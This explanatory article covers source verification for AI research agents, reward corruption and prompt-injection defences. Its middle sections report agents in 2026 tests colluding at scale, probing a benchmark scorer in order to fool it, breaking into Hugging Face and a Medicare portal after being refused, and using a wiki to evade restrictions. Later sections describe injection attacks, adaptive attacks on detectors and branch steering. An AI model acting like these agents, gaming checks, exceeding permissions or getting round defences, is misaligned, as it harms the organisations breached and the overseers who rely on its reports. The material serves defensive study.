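The verifier can also check the last step itself, by calculating f(7, y) or seeing that two colours match. But an agent cannot calculate whether a brake part survived a physical test, and a laboratory can give a detailed, consistent account of a test that never took place. To check physical facts, the agent needs some true answers from elsewhere.

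### Questions with known answers

The vehicle maker could send the laboratory 20 brake samples whose quality it already knows, ten good and ten bad. Suppose that an honest laboratory judges each sample correctly 90% of the time, while one that fakes its tests is right 50% of the time. With a pass mark of 15, the faking laboratory passes about 2% of the time and the honest one fails about 1% of the time. Other tests divide the errors differently:

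| Samples | Pass mark | Faking laboratory passes | Honest laboratory fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 14 | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 4.3% |

The agent should keep the exact score as well as the verdict. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the laboratory is honest by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A score of 15 therefore multiplies the odds by only about 2, while a score of 18 multiplies them by about 1,600.

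The mixture of good and bad samples matters because if 18 of the 20 were good, a laboratory that wrote "passed" on every form without opening the box would score 18. The supplier's own part should go in the same box, with the same kind of coded label. Otherwise, a laboratory in the supplier's pay could test the 20 samples properly and lie only about the supplier's part.

An agent can also test an industry register by looking up failures it already knows about. Famous recalls make poor tests, because a register with falsified obscure entries would probably still have the famous ones correct. Obscure facts that the agent has confirmed independently work better, but it may have few of them.

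### When the answers are honest

If a source is certainly honest, asking it questions with known answers is a waste. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), a paper from MIT and Harvard, studies this easier situation using a cooperative version of the game Battleship. A captain asks questions about where ships are hidden, and a teammate called the spotter, who can see the ships, answers. The spotter can say only "yes" or "no", so the captain can't ask for all the coordinates at once.

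MIT's *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (2026) reports that many language models asked poor questions in the game. Researchers then gave the models a method that tracks many possible boards, gives more weight to those that fit the answers so far, and favours questions that would narrow the possibilities most. With this method, the small model Llama 4 Scout beat humans in 82% of games, up from 8%, and outperformed GPT-5 at about 1% of the cost.

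A truthful yes-or-no answer gives the most information, one bit, when both answers are equally likely. If the spotter makes random mistakes 10% of the time, the best question still gives about half a bit. Smaller models made mistakes as spotters, and having them turn each question into a short program improved their accuracy by 15% on average.

A deliberate liar could imagine a different board and answer every question as if that board were real, so the questions that seemed most informative would mislead the captain most. The captain could expose the lie by asking about squares it had already uncovered. A method that chooses questions only to learn about the ships would never ask about those squares, because the answers could reveal nothing new. An agent that suspects its source has to use some questions to test the source and mix them unpredictably with the rest.

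### How probing fails

The opponent may recognise the test. Suppose the vehicle maker thinks there is a 20% chance that the laboratory fakes its results. If test samples look like any others, a pass at the mark of 15 lowers that chance to about 0.5%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a faking laboratory would recognise the box as a test and examine it as carefully as an honest one would. A pass then lowers the chance of faking only from 20% to about 7%, and sending more samples cannot lower it much further.

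Web agents are easy to recognise if they send many similar requests from one address or use wording that no customer would use. A site that uses cloaking can give correct answers to any request that looks like a test.

A hostile source can pass tests by behaving well only while it is being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. Hidden tests at random times make this harder, but they are best at catching sources that lie often. If one job in 20 is a hidden test and a laboratory falsifies only one job, which may be enough for the deception to succeed, there is only a 5% chance that the job is a test.

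Probing also gives the opponent information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) examines how to probe an opponent's cognitive radar, which adapts its signals to whatever it is tracking. A drone makes deliberate manoeuvres and records the radar's responses to find out whether they fit a consistent goal and what that goal might be.

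The method comes from economics, where it tests whether a shopper's preferences are consistent. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears 50 cents, and a shopper spends a dollar on one apple. The next day the prices are reversed, and the shopper spends a dollar on one pear. Each day the shopper chose one of the more expensive fruit over two of the cheaper one, so no fixed preference in which more fruit is better can explain both choices.

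For the radar, the manoeuvres play the part of prices and the responses play the part of purchases. Afriat's theorem, a result from the 1960s, states that responses β₁ to βₙ to probes α₁ to αₙ are consistent with a fixed goal exactly when there are numbers φ and positive numbers λ that satisfy

φₛ − φₖ − λₖ αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ) ≤ 0

for every pair of observations k and s. Each φ stands for how well a response serves the goal, and each λ for how much a slightly larger budget would have helped. A computer can check quickly whether such numbers exist. If they do, many possible goals fit the data, so the observer obtains a range of goals and can use it to predict later responses. Krishnamurthy also considers how to choose the manoeuvres so that the test mistakes as few radars as possible for goal-directed ones when they are not, while limiting how often it misses a radar that does have a goal.

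The radar tracks the drone throughout, so each manoeuvre that tests the radar also gives the radar another observation. The radar's designer can respond by making it hide its goal, or "act dumb", as Krishnamurthy puts it, though this presumably makes its tracking worse. A drone that met such a radar could conclude that the radar has no consistent goal.

A source can study an agent in the same way, by treating the agent's questions as choices. A register operator who sees repeated lookups of failed brake parts, followed by one for the supplier's part, can guess which entry the agent cares about. The agent can hide its interest by looking up 20 parts in random order, but this takes 20 times as many lookups. But if the supplier can see lookups of its own part, it will still know that somebody has checked that part.

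## How the aim of finding out can lead an agent to act on its surroundings

An agent whose only goal is to find out whether a brake part passed its tests may still act on its surroundings if it has the tools to do so. Work on idealised agents since 2011 gives reasons to think this, and in 2026 OpenAI agents broke into other organisations' computers while trying to find something out. A designer might instead expect the agent to remain an observer, because it has no use for a damaged laboratory or a captured website.

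### Agents that can rewrite their own inputs

In 2011 Ring and Orseau asked what an agent would do if it could control what it sees. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that the agent can program to alter its observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard writes the box as a function d. If the world produces the observation o, the agent sees d(o). The agent falsifies its own observations, unlike in the SA-MDP, where an adversary shows it a false state.

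Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent:

- A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward that arrives as part of its observations.
- A goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal as quickly as possible.
- A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly.
- A knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations that it could not have predicted.

They argue that the first three will all use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent can set it to show the maximum reward forever, the goal-seeking agent can use it to make it look as if the goal has already been reached, and the prediction-seeking agent can use it to make its observations perfectly predictable. As an invented example, suppose the reinforcement-learning agent receives 0.6 reward per step out of a possible 1, and assigns a 10% probability to a box existing. Searching for the box takes five steps, so the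 agent gives up 3 units of reward. If the box exists, the agent gains an extra 0.4 on every later step. The search therefore adds 0.04 per later step on average, which makes up for this loss after 75 steps.

The knowledge-seeking agent has a reason not to use the box, because it learns nothing from an output that it chose itself. Its utility for a history h, up to a fixed final step, is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

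where ρ(h) is the probability that the agent gave to that history beforehand. The less likely the history seemed, the higher it scores. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that this argument needs two conditions: the box can't produce all observations at random with equal probability, and the agent can't already predict the outside world. Ring and Orseau claim only that such an agent won't use the box consistently. Hibbard also notes that their arguments about the other three agents look formal but are not complete proofs.

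An agent that values information about the world gains none by applying a fixed rule to alter its observations, and may lose some, because the rule cannot add facts that the original observations lacked. This makes such an agent useful for research, since it would prefer a true "failed" result to a false "passed" one. But it also has a reason to stop other people from altering its observations, which may mean acting on the people or machines that supply them.

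### Surprise and information

Seeking information differs from seeking unpredictable observations. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter addressed this difference in 2013 with an agent that maximises information gain, the amount by which it expects its beliefs to change. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this agent with an earlier, entropy-seeking one, which maximises the unpredictability of what it sees and so gets distracted by noise.

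Applied to the brake part, the information the agent expects from an observation is

Σₒ Pr(o) Σₛ b(s | o) log₂ ( b(s | o) / b(s) )

Here b(s) is the agent's belief before the observation and b(s | o) its belief afterwards. The inner sum measures how far one possible observation would move the belief, and the outer sum averages over the possible observations. With the 70% starting belief from the original example, three pages compare as follows:

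| Page | Unpredictability | Expected information about the part |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier controls it, so it always reads "passed" | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| It is independent and right 90% of the time | 0.92 bits | 0.46 bits |
| It shows a random six-digit number | 19.9 bits | 0 bits |

An entropy-seeking agent would watch the random numbers forever, while an information-seeking agent would read the independent page. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, shows the same difference in a simulated grid. With a source of random observations next to the starting square, two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched it, while the information-seeking agent ignored it.

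An opponent could easily distract an entropy-seeking agent with noise. The information-seeking agent resists pure noise, but if it is curious about everything, many pages about an irrelevant subject can still occupy it, because its measure counts facts about any subject it is uncertain of. Restricting its curiosity to one question avoids this, but also limits how much there is to learn. For example, an agent that is 70% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question has 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and no investigation can remove more than that on average.

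Neither measure includes a penalty for what the agent does to get its observations. If the supplier controls all five public pages, reading them yields no information, but opening the supplier's internal files might yield nearly 0.88 bits. An agent that maximises only information would open those files if it could.

### Rewards that misreport

Most agents seek knowledge as a means to some other goal. Developers often train them with a reward, such as a score for each finished task, and the score can be wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formalised this problem as the corrupt reward Markov decision process. Each state has a true reward, but the agent sees only the output of a corruption function applied to that reward. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its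 reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if rewards and corruption can take any form, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible policy. As in the earlier results about forged data, the agent can't tell which world it is in. Any set of observed rewards could come from a world where the high readings are right or from one where the worst states produce them. The agent behaves the same way in both, so it must do badly in at least one. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still fail badly when only a few states are corrupt, because the agent seeks the highest reading, which may come from a corrupt state.

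Cross-checks help if the agent can learn about a state without being in it. In the standard set-up, the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state. Suppose instead that the robot can also learn the reward for standing in the shower from other rooms, and that at most q states give corrupt readings. It can then recover the true reward of a state if it gets a reading from one state that it knows to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. With one corrupt state, three readings are enough, since at least two of them must be correct. Fawzi and colleagues found the same factor of two for corrupted sensors.

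The other remedy is to make the agent pursue its reward less aggressively. Suppose there are 100 states whose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one of them may be corrupt. An agent that always picks the state with the highest reading may end up in the corrupt one, with a true reward of zero. If it instead picks at random among the states with readings of at least 0.9, about ten states qualify and at most one of them is corrupt, so its average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent gives up a little reward to lower its risk of ending up in the corrupt state, but the calculation depends on corrupt states being rare.

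A research agent's reward channel may be a program that grades its report. If the grader rewards confident answers with many citations, the agent has a reason to give such answers whether or not they are right. It also has a reason to find out how the grader works, because knowing this could help it get more reward.

### Exploration that destroys the explorer

To find the best way to act, an agent has to try actions whose results it does not know. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that one common standard of success requires so much exploration that the agent will eventually either destroy itself or become unable to destroy itself.

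The standard is strong asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if the gap between its expected reward and the highest expected reward any policy could achieve shrinks to zero over time, in every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. The theorem also needs the "No Heaven Assumption", which rules out environments where the agent comes arbitrarily close to guaranteed maximum reward forever. Without this assumption, the agent might eventually have nothing left to gain by exploring.

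The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any course of action, such as deleting every file within reach. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the agent follows this course at some late date, and that then pays the maximum reward for ever.
2. If the agent stopped trying this course of action, it would see the same things in both worlds and would never collect the maximum reward in the second. It would then fall short of the standard there. To meet the standard everywhere, it must keep trying every course of action infinitely often.
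3. If some course of action always has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, repeated attempts make destruction certain. At 1% per attempt, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

The agent can avoid being destroyed only if its destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that the chance of causing it falls towards zero whatever the agent does. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an agent that can't destroy itself usually has little power over its surroundings.

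The theorem covers any event, not only the agent's own destruction. An agent that met the standard would also eventually crash the laboratory's server or erase the industry register, unless those events became inaccessible first. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover from every mistake, but many real agents cannot.

The theorem's implications for agents that seek knowledge instead of reward are less clear. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. But the theorem by Cohen and colleagues concerns agents that pursue reward and must also succeed in random environments, so it does not automatically apply to knowledge-seeking agents. A knowledge-seeking agent has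 a reason to avoid a move that it expects would destroy it, since it would learn nothing afterwards, but this gives it no reason to avoid destroying a laboratory from which it has nothing more to learn.

Cohen and colleagues propose letting a mentor do the risky exploration. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes hands control to a mentor and observes the results. It does this more often when it expects to learn more, so the handovers become rarer as it learns. Its performance is guaranteed to eventually match or exceed the mentor's. This guarantee is weaker than finding the best policy in every environment, but it does not require the agent to try everything. In a simple simulated world containing irreversible mistakes, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

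The mentor's judgement then limits the agent. If the mentor never tries something useful, the agent may never learn about it, and if an opponent deceives the mentor, the agent may copy the mentor's mistake. A person supervising a research agent also has limited time. But no current research agent has to be optimal in every possible world, so the theorem is best read as a warning against designing one to meet that standard, not as a prediction that every curious agent will come to harm.

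### Why information is a reason to seek access and resources

An agent with more access usually gets better evidence. In the brake part example, reading an infallible private test record at the laboratory would be worth $39,200 more to the vehicle maker than reading a public page that the supplier controls with probability 0.2. This calculation leaves out the laboratory's right to refuse and any damage the agent does while gaining access. The vehicle maker would care about both, but they affect the agent's choice only if the designer includes them in the agent's goal or blocks the action.

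Resources have value for the same reason. More computing time allows more searches, more accounts give access to more pages, and other agents can look in several places at once. *MISR* (2024), a set of tests for language-model agents, notes that knowledge seeking can be a component of power-seeking, which some researchers consider a major source of risk from advanced AI. In its knowledge-seeking tests, agents explore a computer system and answer questions about it. The tests measure whether an agent can gather information, but not whether it would exceed its permissions to do so.

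This incentive is limited when the agent has one well-defined question, because further access is no use once it has a reliable answer. The incentive is strongest when the agent can't settle the question from permitted sources and gets no credit for saying so. Being able to report that the question remains open gives the agent a legitimate way to stop, as long as that report counts as an acceptable result in both its instructions and its training.

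### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

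OpenAI had given the agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into test software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions said that it should use only one specified weakness and would fail if it used any other approach. They did not ask it to investigate Hugging Face. But the benchmark's developers had unintentionally included tasks that were impossible to complete through the specified weakness, roughly 30–40% of the total by their own estimate.

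OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to produce correct flags without completing the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. So they began trying to find out how the scorer worked, hoping to fool it or tamper with it.

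That search led to the attack. The agents expected records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face to contain clues about the scorer, and about 700 agents took part in the break-in. Wijk and colleagues judge that understanding the scorer mattered more to the agents than stealing answer keys, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The researchers add that, as they understand it, OpenAI had not switched on the check that worried the agents, so the flags the agents had in the first hours would have passed.

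Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but could teach the others something about cheating. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for these experiments. The group had come to treat information as a shared resource that mattered more than any one agent's score.

The motive nonetheless differed from Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking. These agents wanted information because they expected it to help them get a passing score, which is closer to the problem of corrupted rewards. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their peers. One researcher suggested that OpenAI's training, which had taught agents to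 collaborate in some cases, might explain why they followed requests from other agents, but the investigation did not cover that question.

Accounts of the motive changed. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. The later judgement rests on better evidence, since the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and nearly all the messages on the main board. But they had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They could not question the unreleased model behind the other 95%. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the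 report, although the investigators say that the text discloses any removals important to their conclusions.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks and said that the models had been operating under reduced safeguards. The main facts are therefore not in dispute, but how much each cause contributed remains uncertain. Fewer agents would have had a reason to cheat if all the tasks had been possible, and they could not have organised an attack on this scale without a way to communicate. Large budgets also contributed by letting some agents keep working for days.

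### The Medicare statistics portal

The clearest case of an information-gathering task leading to a break-in happened in Australia the month before. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine, and the agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent first sought routine access to the portal's statistics. According to Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles, it broke in after the portal refused it certain information.

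The portal's operator had kept some files private, and the agent treated the refusal as an obstacle, although no opponent was trying to mislead it. A designer who wants an agent to keep looking when evidence is hidden has to deal with this problem, because a legitimate refusal can look to the agent just like an attempt to hide something.

The agent also wrote a file to the server. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, in an email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email in a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. Creating even a small file changes the source, so the agent went beyond both passive observation and probing. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient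 records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept any continuing access. Marles described the impact as relatively minor.

OpenAI's explanation of the breach is consistent with the agent's assignment. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes the company as saying that its models were trying to look up answers and available statistics for questions about Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that, at a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer called the breach accidental. That description is fair if it means that nobody at OpenAI asked for the breach, but it fits the agent's conduct less well, since Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal's blocks were clearly telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them.

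The accounts also differ on what the agent did elsewhere. In September, Marles said that its contact with three other government sites appeared to have been "entirely normal", with only public information accessed. One of the sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute before it turned to the Medicare portal. Both accounts may be literally true, because the failed attempt yielded no private data, but trying to get it is not ordinary browsing.

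These accounts paraphrase the agent's task instead of quoting it, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had told the agent to use only public data. They also omit the agent's written reasoning, which might show whether it understood the refusals as a limit on what it was allowed to do. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so its conduct is weak evidence of how often a released product would do the same.

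OpenAI's security team documented the incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, while reviewing past tests and training runs. Services Australia learned of it only from OpenAI's email in September. A principal that reads only the finished report may therefore never discover how its agent obtained the figures.

### Incidents with other causes

Other incidents from the same summer look similar but are weaker evidence about the effects of seeking information. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute found during its cybersecurity tests that models had taken actions on the real internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet. The researchers were also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in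 a fictional test. According to OpenAI, the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

OpenAI also describes an incident during tests run by Irregular, an outside evaluator. The models were told to find hidden information by exploiting weaknesses, so breaking in was the task. When an agent in such a test reaches a real system, the likely causes include unclear instructions and faulty isolation. The agent may have kept to its assigned task but had the wrong target.

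eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, citing Reuters and outside researchers, reports that agents with timed tasks that involved retrieving information from the web used a German-language programming wiki as a message board from May 2026. They exchanged answers and ways around restrictions there. Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits, while the researchers attributed about 17,000 to the agents. The agents kept posting after the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages.

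The tasks gave the agents a reason to obtain one another's answers, and a technical fault allowed them to share those answers. OpenAI had intended the agents' environment to let them read the internet but not write to it. It classed the incident as misalignment, according to Fortune, but did not say when it had learned of it.

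## Agents limited to looking and reporting

OpenAI had intended the agents that posted on the German wiki to read the internet without writing to it. A scouting-only design depends on read-only limits like this. Engineers have to enforce them outside the model, because an opponent who hijacks the model can make it ignore its instructions, and because removing tools doesn't change the agent's goal. The available designs differ in which attacks from a hostile page they stop and how much useful research they prevent.

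### Read-only tools

The simplest limit is to give the agent tools that can search and fetch but cannot send, edit, buy or delete. If the distributor's page hijacks the agent researching the brake part, the agent still can't alter the industry register or email the supplier. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

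An agent can leak data just by fetching a page, because a web address can carry data. If the agent follows an injected instruction to open an address on the supplier's server with the vehicle maker's notes added to the end, the supplier can read the notes in its server log. *CapLite* (2026), which tests defences for small language models, includes an attack of this kind. The attack succeeded in 85 of 168 attempts against undefended agents and in none against the paper's own defence, which checks the destination of every read.

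An agent can also break rules just by reading, even when no opponent interferes. On the Medicare portal, OpenAI's agent mostly read files, but the files were private. Read-only tools therefore need limits on where the agent may read as well as on what it may do.

### Browsing from stored copies

ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode restricts browsing to stored copies of pages. In this mode, no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

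The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the design and linked it to what he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which a system can access private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. Lockdown Mode restricts the third.

Lockdown Mode protects the user's data but does little for the accuracy of the answer. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer, and that data might still leak, for example through connected apps. The setting also severely limits research, because search results may be limited or out of date and it turns off deep research and agent mode. A vehicle maker using it could not send ChatGPT's research agent to investigate the brake part.

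A designer could restrict a research agent to stored copies of web pages. The supplier of a page would not see the agent open it and could not prepare a special version for that visit, though it might have shown one to the crawler that made the copy. A stored page also can't respond to new input, so the agent could not probe its sources.

### Detecting injected instructions

A detector looks for injected text containing instructions for the agent. It doesn't restrict the agent's tools or web access, so the agent stays nearly as useful unless the detector raises false alarms. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) runs a small guard model alongside a web agent. If the guard flags a step, the user has to approve it or the task ends. Two versions of the guard caught 96.8% and 98.4% of injections in test pages made in the same way as their training pages.

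Detectors often do worse on unfamiliar pages. Prompt-Guard-1, an older detector, caught 93.4% of injections in the same test, but it also flagged about 81% of the harmless pages. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different test in which Prompt-Guard-1 caught only 32.1% of injections and BrowseSafe, a detector built for web agents, caught 19.4%.

Recent general-purpose models did much better in that test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 97.4% of injections, but it also flagged about one harmless page in six. If those errors were independent, it would have about a 60% chance of flagging at least one of five harmless pages. Ordinary pages might cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless pages in the test had innocent messages added in the same places as the attacks.

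These figures come from attacks prepared in advance, and detectors have a much worse record against attackers who adapt. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which attackers tailored their text to the defence they faced. In one, attackers broke all eight defences, with success rates above 50%. The other reported success rates above 90% against twelve defences. Some adaptive attacks need information about the defence that a brake supplier would probably lack, but anyone can experiment on a publicly available detector. Cao and colleagues trained a detector against an adapting attacker and report that it withstands such attacks, though an attacker using different methods might still get past it.

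In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers tested how well nine set-ups kept secrets from an AI attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Across more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was a filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A program can search an answer for a secret it already knows, but it has no similar way to recognise a false test result.

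### Keeping the reader apart from the planner

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, assumes that the model reading untrusted text may be hijacked and gives that model no tools to misuse. A privileged model has the tools and makes the plan but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text. For the brake part, the process could run as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the vehicle maker's question and plans the work before anyone opens a page: fetch the five pages, extract the verdict from each and put them in a report.
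2. Ordinary software fetches the first page and passes it to the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model extracts the verdict.
4. The software stores the verdict under a name such as VERDICT1. The privileged model can use this name in its plan but cannot see the text behind it.
5. After repeating this for the other pages, the software inserts the verdicts into the report.

An injected order to email the vehicle maker's files would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot send email.

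CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, extends this pattern. The privileged model writes its plan as a computer program, and the software that runs the program records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a set of rules. One rule might forbid sending anything derived from private files to an address found on a web page. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that, in one example plan with such records, no call to send data gets through, whatever the quarantined model does.

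Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its rules. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when CaMeL ran without them on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

Other tests found a large loss of usefulness. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences on newly written attack cases. *CapLite* tested 15 small models, some of which had trouble writing the programs that CaMeL requires. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen.

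| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% without CaMeL, 2.5% with it | 27.5% with CaMeL |
| *CapLite* | For theft through web requests, 85 of 168 without CaMeL and none with it | While under attack, 50.2% without CaMeL and 27.2% with it |
| Foerster and colleagues | The design rules out actions that are not in the plan | Of 109 tasks that an undefended Claude agent had completed, 28% in one attempt and 57% within five |

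In the first of these tests, the detector PromptArmor may look like the better choice because it completed 90% of tasks, although it let through 7.5% of attacks. The attack rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests the test had only about 40 cases, so 2.5% and 7.5% would differ by two cases. A fixed set of cases also can't show how PromptArmor would fare against an attacker who adapts to it, whereas CaMeL's protection against injected commands does not depend on recognising them. How much CaMeL reduces performance varies with the task and the model. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the reduction in earlier tests as comparatively modest and expect it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs.

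Research is a hard case for this design. *Twin Agent* (2026) explains that a plan made before reading cannot directly use what the agent later discovers, unless the system allows replanning or limited feedback. Without these, if the mechanics' forum mentions a recall number, the agent will look it up only if the privileged model already included that step in the plan.

One remedy is to plan for many possibilities. Plans from Foerster and colleagues' system averaged about 40 branches, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run did not use. But an attacker can choose among the branches by falsifying what the quarantined model sees, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement was disguised as a cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's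 website.

Another remedy is to consult the privileged model after every step while still hiding the untrusted text from it. Foerster and colleagues tested this with a related design called Fides. Fides completed about as many tasks, but increased the text the models had to process about 30-fold, compared with 1.9-fold for CaMeL.

Some designers loosen the separation instead. In *ORBIT* (2026), the quarantined model writes a prose summary for the privileged model and is instructed to describe any orders it finds in neutral language, not repeat them. The summary can carry much more of the evidence. But an attacker who has hijacked the quarantined model can also influence the summary, so the separation no longer guarantees that injected orders won't reach the privileged model.

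### Masking parts of a page

A web agent usually needs to see a page to use it. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) let the agent see the site's own menus and text but replace each review, comment or advertisement with a labelled placeholder. To learn what is behind a placeholder, the agent asks a quarantined model a question and specifies the form of the answer. The answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list of at most ten options, so it cannot be an order to visit the attacker's site.

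Strengthened attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent and never against an agent with masking. When the researchers deliberately left one untrusted part of the page unmasked, 6% of attacks succeeded. On ten test websites, masking preserved the agents' success rates and raised the cost to between 1.05 and 1.84 times the original. On GitLab, a platform for software projects, the agents could not complete tasks that required free text, such as finding a contributor's name, unless a user approved the extracted text.

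Masking works only if the site's owner is honest and somebody marks the untrusted parts correctly. It suits a forum with an honest operator and a few dishonest members, but not the distributor's catalogue if the supplier owns the distributor, because the forgery would be in the site's own text. An agent that doesn't know which owners are honest would have to mask all five pages in full and rely entirely on the quarantined model's answers.

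### When the untrusted text is the evidence

Read-only tools, stored copies, CaMeL and masking do not stop a forged test result from reaching the report. A forged result contains no instructions for the agent to ignore, and the quarantined model can extract it perfectly.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines an injection by the authority of its source instead of by its wording. In its main example, an agent decides the refund for a damaged item. The user has told it to take the amount from the sales platform's records, which allow $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence submitted. The buyer has no authority over the amount, so the claim counts as an injection even if it contains no instructions. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, the buyer would be the right source, and a lie would be ordinary misinformation, which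 usually takes independent evidence to expose.

The researchers wrote 90 cases of this kind and tested them on five models. Some planted texts asked for the larger refund. Others said that the displayed amount left out a repair allowance or that the larger total was the authorised one. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time. Restricting which tools the agent could call, and how it could call them, reduced this only to 15.4%, because the agent called the right tool with the wrong amount. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of direct requests to 2.4%, but texts that reinterpreted a figure still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and false statements of fact succeeded 12.1% of the time.

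The vehicle maker could assign authority in the same way by telling its agent to accept test results only from the laboratory. The agent could then ignore the distributor's claim, but it would have no protection if the laboratory's own listing was false.

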